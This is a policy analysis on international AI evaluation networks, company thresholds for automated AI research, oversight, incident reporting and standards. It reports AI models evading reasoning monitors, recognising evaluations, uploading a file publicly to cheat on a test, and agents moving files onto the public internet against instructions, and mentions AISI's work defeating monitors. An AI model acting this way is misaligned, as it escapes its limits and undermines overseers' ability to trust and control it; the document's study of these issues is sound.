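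The institutes also learned to be careful about token limits. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, because the model was mostly repeating unproductive steps. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and later found that larger allowances did raise the measured ability of newer ones. The 2.5-million limit is therefore outdated, but evaluators can still choose a limit the same way, by trying several on a few tasks and setting it beyond the point where more tokens stop helping.

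The agents also ran into bugs in the test's virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look weaker than they were.

### A new name

In December 2025, members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The Network took its current name there, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's stated reason was that the Network's priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the work as a way to build the trust people need before they adopt AI.

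The Network has dropped "safety" from its name, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The word had already fallen out of favor in the US. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming of the American institute as "pivoting away from 'safety'", and NIST removed the word from the name of its industry consortium in May 2026. The Network plausibly dropped the word from its own name to keep the US involved. The timing fits, since the American institute (then called CAISI) hosted the San Diego meeting after staying out of the last two joint tests.

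American officials see the Network differently from some of their partners. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

The new name probably changed the members' daily work very little, since all three joint tests had been about measurement. It may do more to limit their future work. The 2024 mission statement covered reducing risks as well as measuring them. A network devoted to measurement can easily write a test for research agents, but a member that dislikes regulation now has a stronger argument against the network telling companies how to supervise those agents.

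### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026, the Network published a list of eight points of agreement about evaluations. Besides having a clear purpose and matching the test conditions to it, evaluators should:

- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
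- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

Much of this follows from the joint tests. The institutes had found the maths discrepancy by reading transcripts, and they based the case for testing in several languages on their own results. NIST called the consensus "preliminary", but AISI, which published the list for the Network, didn't use that word.

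The members left five questions open. They hadn't settled which measurements matter most when time and money are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible report templates should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including tools and other software, but not on how to do so. They disagreed about whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm.

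Risk models matter a good deal for automated AI research because an AI system that can speed up a training run is not obviously dangerous, unlike one that can write a chemical weapon recipe. To call it dangerous, an evaluator needs to argue what the faster research would produce and why safeguards would fail to keep up. Without such a risk model, a high score on a research test shows only that the system is useful to its developer.

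Three institutes have since published papers answering some of the open questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments and judging how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about purposes and methods, but to withhold details such as biological datasets and successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises starting with the decision that a test will inform, and running a cheap test first to see whether a thorough one is worthwhile. The Network has not adopted these recommendations.

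### The July 2026 guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed their most detailed publication so far, *Best Practice*. The guide covers "automated evaluation" for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they didn't build. "Automated" here describes only the scoring, so the term doesn't mean that the model is doing AI research. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry exam marked by a program is an automated evaluation. The term would not apply if human experts judged papers written by an AI research agent, even though the research itself was automated.

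Most of the guide is practical advice on choosing a benchmark, writing the code, keeping records and finding errors. Its most useful recommendation is to divide the questions into three separate sets. This addresses a problem from the pilot, where the American team got a higher score by spending longer on its prompts. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to suit a set of questions can end up measuring how well the prompts fit those questions.

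Suppose an evaluator has a benchmark of 200 questions. She explores 4 by hand and notices that the model often answers in the wrong format. She uses another 150 for tuning and tries ten prompts on them. She doesn't look at the remaining 46 until she has chosen the best prompt, and she reports only the score on those 46.

Suppose that the ten prompts are equally good and that the model would get 60% right with any of them in the long run. On 46 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 7 percentage points. If she tried all ten prompts on those questions and reported the best result, it would average about 71%, assuming that luck affected each prompt's score independently. In practice, the same questions would be hard for every prompt, so the error would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high. If she chooses the prompt on other questions first, the expected score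 is the correct 60%.

The disadvantage is that, on a small benchmark, using more questions to tune the prompt makes the result less precise. With 46 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, so she couldn't confidently tell a model that gets 60% right from one that gets 70%. The guide presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that someone with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

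The guide advises checking AI judges against human ones on a representative sample, and warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favour tasks that a machine can easily score. This is a serious problem for tests of AI research, because a program can't score how well a research question was chosen.

The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, or advice on building new tests or interpreting results, though it refers readers elsewhere for some of these. The institutes had found the problem with prompts by November 2024 but took another 20 months to produce joint written guidance on it. In roughly the same period, the time horizon that METR measured for the strongest models grew more than twentyfold.

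### What pairs of institutes have done

Some of the most valuable cooperation has been between pairs of institutes. In April 2024, the UK and US signed an agreement to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to AISI. Within months, they used it to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and they published the results in November and December 2024. The Network's own reports don't describe any joint test of an unreleased model.

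The partnership survived the change of American government. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They also wrote a paper on how to analyse the logs of AI tests, which the Network's guide recommends. But their agreement to share access depends on both governments' willingness to keep to it, and it did not protect the UK two months later, when the White House asked companies to hold back new models.

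The UK has made similar agreements with other countries. It began working with France's computer science institute, Inria, in February 2024, and announced a partnership with Canada's institute that May. An agreement with Australia in May 2026 covers best practices in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. In June 2026 the UK issued a joint statement with Germany, which belongs to the Network only through the EU. All these examples come from the British institute's own records, which probably makes the UK look more central than it is.

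Working in pairs is quicker and limits the risk of leaks, but other countries see the results only if the pair shares them. Kenya helped design and analyse the agent test and contributed ten fraud tasks, which it would not have done in a British-American test.

### How much of this bears on automated AI research?

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, has called the Network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations". In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she calls for linking its work to the United Nations' scientific panel. Her praise is fair for the Network's measurement work, which began with three teams who couldn't agree on a maths score. But the Network has achieved little on automated AI research. No joint test gave an agent a research task, and neither of the 2026 documents deals with the subject.

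The six aspects of risk assessment come closest to a principle that would apply to automated AI research. If assessors repeat their work throughout development, as the statement recommends, they should also examine a model while a company is using it internally. But the statement also says assessors should estimate a risk's impact as if the model were part of a system "deployed to users". A research agent used only inside a company could do great harm by weakening the next model's safety training, so the members would have to widen that wording to cover internal use.

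The hacking part of the agent test would be the easiest to adapt. An institute could replace the puzzles with research tasks, such as repairing a broken training script or improving a small model's score, and still repeat attempts, vary the token limits and read transcripts. The new test would cost more, because many research tasks need chips for training, while a hacking puzzle runs on an ordinary computer. The institutes would also have to use unpublished problems, since an agent with internet access could otherwise look up the answer.

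The work on AI judges also matters to companies that have AI systems review their research agents' output. The error rates in the agent test came from older models and tasks about fraud and leaks, so they are weak evidence of how well today's models review training code. But the institutes could repeat the comparison with training code.

Better tests would show more about what a model can do, but governments also need to know how much research companies have already handed over to AI. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody reports this systematically. The information is in the companies' own records of who did which work and which chips they used, but the Network does not ask for such records in any of its documents.

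The closest the Network has come to working on automated AI research is a plan for further best practices. After the Seoul meeting, UK AISI wrote that members would work on these "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities". Guidance on testing agents would also help with research agents, even if it never mentioned them. UK AISI's list of posts includes nothing new from the Network between 23 July and 11 November 2026. Other members may have published something elsewhere, but if the Network has begun work on automated AI research, it hasn't widely publicised it.

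The UK has gone further by itself. Its institute, AISI, says that in 2024 it paid Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how they expected AI research to be automated and how to test for this. In July 2026, AISI described its attempts to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own agents, and in October it set out the technical practices that it thinks those companies most urgently need. So the UK, as the network's coordinator, already has much of the expertise for a joint project, but it would still need the support of the US, which has the most influence over the companies involved.

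## What would shared guidelines for automated AI research contain?

Parts of a guideline for automated AI research already exist, but in separate documents that use different definitions. AI companies have set their own capability thresholds, California has a law that covers internal use of models, and the EU has deadlines for reporting incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology finds broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

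UK AISI has promised draft standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management before the G20 summit in Florida. A complete guideline would need to go slightly further and define how to measure automation, when stronger safeguards apply, what people must oversee, how companies should assess the risks of internal use, and which incidents they should report and how quickly.

### OpenAI's plan for the institutes

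The most direct proposal to the institutes so far is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, posted on 21 September 2026. The institutes would help write technical standards, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the US institute, then called CAISI, would run the process with national industry bodies. OpenAI stressed that the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements".

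The standards would cover how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company; human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review; and how to classify, track and report incidents. OpenAI wants the incident standards to apply both to tests and to the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

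NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI wants many countries involved because national rules on evaluation and reporting already differ, which makes it hard for governments to compare risks or respond together. InfoCom also points out that few countries have much expertise in frontier models. Both points are right, and the Network's trouble with a single maths benchmark shows how easily definitions diverge even among willing partners.

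OpenAI compares its plan to aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep national authority. The comparison supports a stricter system than the one OpenAI proposes. National regulators certify each type of airliner before it can carry passengers, and a country that departs from an international standard has to notify the other treaty members. Shared standards work well in aviation partly because licensing gives airlines and manufacturers a strong reason to meet them.

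OpenAI's list of institutes is also odd because it includes Germany and India, which aren't members of the Network in their own right, and leaves out the EU's AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers over developers. A US-led process without the AI Office might move faster, but European companies and regulators would have less reason to adopt the result.

### Measuring automation

A company can truthfully report very different levels of automation depending on what it counts. Suppose its researchers complete 1,000 tasks in a month, and 700 take an hour each while 300 take ten hours each. If AI leads all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it leads 70% of the tasks but only 19% of the working time. If the long tasks also use nearly all the chips, AI directs almost none of the company's computing power.

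Anthropic's index counts tasks, while OpenAI has published how many hours of agent work each researcher directs, so these figures can't be used to compare how much each company has automated. A guideline could fix this by requiring every company to report the automated share of its tasks, working time and computing power, along with how often people had to step in. Companies could estimate all of these figures from their own logs without difficulty.

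The figures would still mix very different kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues propose a taxonomy of activities that bear on self-improvement, and found that no system that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. These are the activities a government would most want to know about. A reporting form could therefore record who chose the research question, who approved the experiment and who decided what to do with the result. Governments could then distinguish a company where AI did 90% of the coding from one where AI had also started to choose the questions.

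Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the proposals of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want more information in five categories:

- the science of AI progress in general
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents they have had
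- the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave.

They recommend a legal duty to disclose only for the last two categories, along with protection for whistleblowers. Companies would publish the rest voluntarily. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably know the main technical trends already, so publishing them would reveal little, and that the public's interest in knowing each company's level of automation outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. They accept that some breakthroughs should be disclosed only to the US government.

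This seems right about general trends, but voluntary disclosure is a weak way to find out how much of its research a company has automated. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment because the details might help other developers move faster. A company would have even more reason to stop publishing its automation figures if automation started to put it ahead of competitors, which is when governments would need the figures most. A better clause would require companies to report the figures confidentially to their national institute and let the institutes publish industry totals.

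### The thresholds that companies use

A measure becomes useful for safety when someone must act once it reaches a certain value. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI research, but base them on different things. The table gives the definitions from the policies they published in 2025.

| Threshold | Definition | What it triggers | Declared reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and adequate safeguards before release | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
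| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has suitable safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Stronger security, and a written case on the risk that the model pursues unwanted aims | Not publicly |
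| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | AI causes two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year | Stronger security still | Not publicly |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Not publicly |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and a safety case | Not publicly |

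A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Companies can change these policies whenever they like. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy with a broader threshold, which covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI was working on a new framework in August, so its November rating may be based on slightly different wording from the table's.

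OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a chapter on self-improvement with evaluations for the High level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, presented alongside it, does not. Astra's rating is the first public declaration that a released model has reached a threshold for AI research. OpenAI described Astra as the first such model it had released externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached the level earlier. The date of internal use is the one that matters for automated research.

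OpenAI released the model with a High rating, as its rules allow. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A Critical capability could open new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In both cases, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

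The differences between the companies' definitions matter most when those definitions are applied to the same facts. At a hypothetical company, each researcher directs several days of agent work every day. The agents are as useful as good mid-career engineers, but half of their longer tasks fail without human help, and nobody thinks an agent could do a junior researcher's whole job. The company's models are improving twice as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024. Its managers attribute half of the extra speed to AI and half to new chips.

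| Threshold | Has this company reached it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes, since every researcher has the help of at least one capable engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, since a new generation takes half as long, not a fifth |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | No, since agents can't do the whole job |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Unclear, since progress has doubled but AI caused only part of the increase |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably, depending on what counts as "substantially" |
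| Google DeepMind, automation | No |

OpenAI's policy would require this company to strengthen its security. Google DeepMind's would probably also require a safety case before the company used the model widely for its own research. Anthropic's 2025 policy might not require anything. The company might reach Anthropic's higher threshold, AI R&D-5, before the lower one, AI R&D-4, because the higher threshold depends on how fast the whole company progresses and the lower one depends on what a single model can do.

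A government that relied on company labels could therefore think OpenAI's models were more dangerous than Anthropic's when OpenAI simply had a lower threshold. It would also penalise companies for being candid, since the company that says it has reached a threshold attracts the attention.

A shared threshold should not depend on judgments about what AI caused, because nobody can make them reliably. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic and still found the evidence open to several interpretations. It would be easier to agree on whether AI leads half of a company's research by working time, or whether agents can alter a training run without a person's approval. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson's paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, considers how to tell self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger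 safeguards. A threshold based on configurations seems promising because a model that can only suggest code poses much less risk than the same model with permission to launch training runs. A company could also get back below such a threshold by narrowing the model's permissions, which wouldn't work if the threshold were based on ability alone.

Governments also have to decide what happens when a company reaches the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. Fist and colleagues prefer to give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would burden companies less, so they would be more likely to admit that they had reached the threshold. But somebody would have to be able to tell risky research from safe research, and an improvement in training efficiency could easily be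 both. OpenAI has said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slows the progress of its own models.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a different kind of threshold, a common limit on how powerful models can become. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Developers would commit not to cross an agreed level of perplexity, together with other measures, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

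Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), their post left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

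Some advantages of perplexity are that it is a single number, developers can compute it early in training, and it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities could appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

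If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of L corresponds to a perplexity of e^L, so GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and GPT-4 about 2.5. A loss of 0.69 would mean a perplexity of 2, as in a fair coin toss. The drop in loss from GPT-4 to that level is nearly three times as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't see. Other companies would get different numbers on their own code, which might be more or less predictable. Even on the same text, perplexity per token isn't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The first has a total loss of 250 and the second 240, so the second model predicts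 the passage better despite its worse score per token.

An institute could solve both problems by keeping a secret set of texts and measuring the loss per character on each company's servers. It would need to replace the texts regularly in case they leaked into training data.

Gains from reinforcement learning are harder to deal with because perplexity doesn't capture them. A company could respect the limit while its agents kept getting stronger. The limit might even encourage this, since companies would move their effort to whatever it didn't cover. Pachocki recognises the problem and wants several measures, but most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the others and deciding what to do when their results conflict.

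He also attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If so, a limit on model power would restrain AI progress whatever its cause, even in companies that had barely automated their research. That makes it a different policy from a guideline on automated research, with much greater downsides, though some people would consider its broader reach an advantage. Combining the two could make it harder to agree on either.

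### What people must oversee

A clause on oversight could start by listing the processes that most need human review, which OpenAI's September plan left for the institutes to specify. Good candidates include changes to the program that scores the next model, changes to the software that monitors agents, and any request from an agent for wider permissions. Companies already require a second person to approve changes of this kind by employees, and agents should arguably face the same requirement.

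Shared guidelines could require a company to show that its reviewers catch faults in the changes AI agents make. The company would plant known faults among those changes and count how many the reviewers found, whether the reviewers were people, AI systems or both. A duty only to review changes would be easy to meet without careful checking, because a tired employee can approve a hundred of them in an afternoon.

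Measuring how often reviewers miss faults requires many planted faults. If reviewers find all 50 faults in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When reviewers miss none, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of faults, so to show a miss rate below 1%, they would have to find all 300 faults in a test. The planted faults would also have to resemble those that agents make, which companies could achieve by reusing past mistakes.

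Monitoring needs a similar test, and companies should repeat it for every new model. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning, according to the OpenAI system card that Mowshowitz quotes. The newer model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz concludes that reading a model's reasoning has lost, or will soon lose, its value where it matters most, although monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. Even if he is too pessimistic, a company that certified its monitor on GPT-6 Astra and kept using it for the next model would have overestimated its protection.

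A guideline should therefore set the result a monitor has to achieve and leave the method open. One of Pachocki's examples of a milestone is an alternative to monitoring a model's reasoning. A rule requiring companies to read their models' reasoning could keep them spending money on that method even if it stopped working, and discourage them from looking for an alternative.

### Internal use and incidents

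Existing law addresses internal deployment and incidents more fully than anything else a guideline would cover. The table compares four texts. The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models.

| Text | Status | Internal use | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
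| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California's law | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Covers loss of control, including through AI that improves AI, but may not reach models that never go on sale | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Developers publish how they review risks before internal deployment, and send confidential reports to the Department of Commerce | 72 hours |

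These texts show that a duty to assess internal use is politically possible, and companies already plan around them. OpenAI's governance framework for its duties in California and the EU applies mainly to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The risks of automated research are much broader and include unintentional mistakes that spread from one model to the next.

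Another weakness is that California receives a summary after the fact, normally once a quarter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, so a model could be used inside a company, help build its successor and be out of date before the state received anything about it. A guideline for automated research would work better if it required an assessment before a model first gets access to training code, and another whenever the company widens the model's permissions. The closest precedent is Google DeepMind's safety case for large-scale internal use, although the company decides for itself when the threshold applies.

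Existing definitions of an incident also fit automated research poorly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government about a breach that it had already documented. California's 15-day reporting limit probably wouldn't have applied, because the state's definition covers incidents such as deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk. An agent that took non-public data from a foreign statistics portal without hurting anyone doesn't obviously fit.

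According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require developers to report internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Requiring developers to report a new ability before it does any harm is a good idea. But "unprompted" could exclude nearly every case, since research agents normally work on instructions.

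The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI introduced its own disclosure scheme on 16 September, along with details of six previously undisclosed incidents. Researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI intends to disclose incidents before it has finished investigating them, and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Such criteria would be a major improvement, because OpenAI's own employees currently decide which incidents are serious, and disclosing those incidents would embarrass the company.

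The common severity levels that OpenAI wants could start from incidents like these. The lowest level might cover incidents in which an agent breaks a rule inside a sealed test, which companies could report in a monthly batch. A middle level might cover those in which an agent reaches the outside world without doing obvious damage. In October 2025, for instance, an OpenAI model that couldn't find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and later tried to cite it. Companies could have 72 hours to report incidents at this level, and 24 hours to report the most serious ones, in which an agent enters another organisation's systems or tampers with the training of a future model.

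Even reports of the least serious incidents would be valuable. An agent that uploads a file to cheat on a test has found a way out of its environment, and another agent could use the same route to send out something more important. In April 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents were instructed to use only local files but had trouble sharing them with one another, so one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. A single company might dismiss either incident as a curiosity, but an institute that received similar reports from four companies would recognise a common weakness.

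All these deadlines start when a company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report. The guideline would also need to require companies to look for incidents. The US agencies' ten voluntary practices are a good starting point because they cover both detection and reporting. The institutes could adopt them with few changes, and American companies would find it awkward to reject their own government's advice.

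### How guidance becomes a formal standard

A document from the Network would be only guidance. To become an international standard, it would normally go through a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's AI subcommittee, SC 42, has produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risks, not that a particular model is safe.

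The committee's members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. A country proposes the project, experts write a working draft, and the committee comments on it until the members are broadly satisfied. The draft then goes to a 12-week vote, which it passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A final vote may follow before publication. China takes part on the same terms as the US, which could help a standard spread beyond the Network but would also make disagreement more likely.

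ISO committees usually plan to develop a standard in 18, 24 or 36 months. If the institutes proposed a project in January 2027 on the 24-month schedule, the standard would appear in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. METR's time horizon has doubled about every five months, and at that rate it would grow nearly thirtyfold in those two years.

Some routes are faster. ISO can publish a technical specification with less agreement than a full standard requires. NIST has experimented with "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then hands to a standards body so the committee doesn't have to start from nothing. The Network's best practices could serve the same purpose. An approved outside organisation can also submit a finished specification directly for a vote. A group connected to the Linux Foundation did this with OpenChain, a specification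 for managing open-source licences, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2020.

OpenAI may be preparing for such a route. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards and other frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI also takes part in SC 42 and NIST's AI consortium, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

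This raises a worry about favouritism, because the same company has proposed the process, the areas it should cover and a limit based on a measure that it computes on its own code. Even without writing anything dishonest, a company can gain from a standard by choosing definitions that suit the records it already keeps, since competitors then have to rebuild their systems. Fixed costs also favour large companies. Ten compliance staff would be 0.2% of a workforce of 5,000, but 10% of a workforce of 100.

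Excluding the companies would be worse, because they know far more about automated research than anyone else. A committee without them might have required measures used in 2024, such as the share of code that AI writes, which has since been of little use to governments. The institutes could reduce the risk of favouritism by writing the guidelines themselves, publishing each company's comments, and testing each definition at two or three competing companies before adopting it. California's revenue threshold is a reasonable way to address fixed costs, though it would exempt a small company with a very capable research agent.

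Early standards can also keep a bad measure in use. The 2.5-million-token limit from the Network's test of hacking agents was outdated within about a year. If an ISO standard had included that limit, evaluators might still be using it, and companies could have passed an official test with models much more capable than their scores suggested. Companies also optimize for whatever a standard measures, which makes a poor measure worse over time.

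The danger is much smaller for clauses that would still be useful if AI research turned out to work quite differently from what anyone expects. One example is a common format for incident reports. Another is a rule that evaluators must disclose which system they tested, what tools it had and how hard they tried to get its best performance, which OpenAI already recommends. The institutes could send these clauses to a standards body now. They could keep thresholds and required test results in guidance that they revise every six months, and have the formal standard refer to the latest version.

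The choice also affects national law. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for national requirements on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Its earlier blueprint would write parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and override the states' own rules, as a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology explains. The US institute would have to evaluate the most capable models, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* notes that the blueprint is unclear about what should happen if an evaluation finds a model too dangerous to deploy. One national rule would be simpler for companies than several state laws. But if Congress adopted a weak measure of automation, California and New York would have to wait for Congress to correct it.

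## How could institutes check what happens inside an AI company?

Any guideline on automated research would depend on four things that a company knows and outsiders usually don't: how much of the research AI does, who reviews that work, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the company has reported its incidents. National AI institutes are best at testing models, which helps mainly with thresholds. They need access to the company's records and staff to check the rest.

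| What the company claims | Most useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads 30% of our research | Records of agents' work, accounts of computing power | The company decides what counts as a task |
| People review every risky change | Permission settings, a sample of changes, attempts to get past the monitors | A reviewer may approve a change without reading it |
| Our models are below the threshold | Tests of research ability, data on the pace of progress | Tests go out of date, and the strongest models may be missing |
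| We have reported every serious incident | Raw logs, the internal list of incidents, protected reports from staff | The company may not have noticed an incident |

### Matching evidence to claims

An institute can test research ability with little more than access to the model. It gives an agent a task, such as speeding up a training script, and compares the result with a skilled person's. But the best of these tests are becoming less useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and that its second Risk Report, covering February to July 2026, still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. The Star reports that UK AISI studies whether they recognise when they are being tested.

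Anthropic's February 2026 case about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research relied partly on a staff survey, along with non-public tests and monitoring. METR (2026) reviewed the case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took Anthropic's planned revisions into account and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people have difficulty answering such questions accurately.

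In a later poll, Anthropic employees using its strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR estimated that the speed-up for the whole company was about 2 times. Both could be true, since a researcher who codes 12 times as fast still has to wait for chips. But a government that used the poll to judge whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold would be badly misled.

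Records of computing power use are harder to get wrong. The software that assigns chips to jobs can record who or what started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An evaluator can add up the chip-hours to see what share went to experiments that agents launched, and can check whether the records are complete. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its records add up to 2.1 million, it has to explain the other 300,000, which might be idle chips or an unrecorded training run.

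METR used such data to study why Anthropic's models were improving faster. After seeing the company's figures, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that this figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The study also shows why evaluators need data on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier estimated its speed-up at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it included models that were not yet public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it would grow if companies kept their best models internal for longer.

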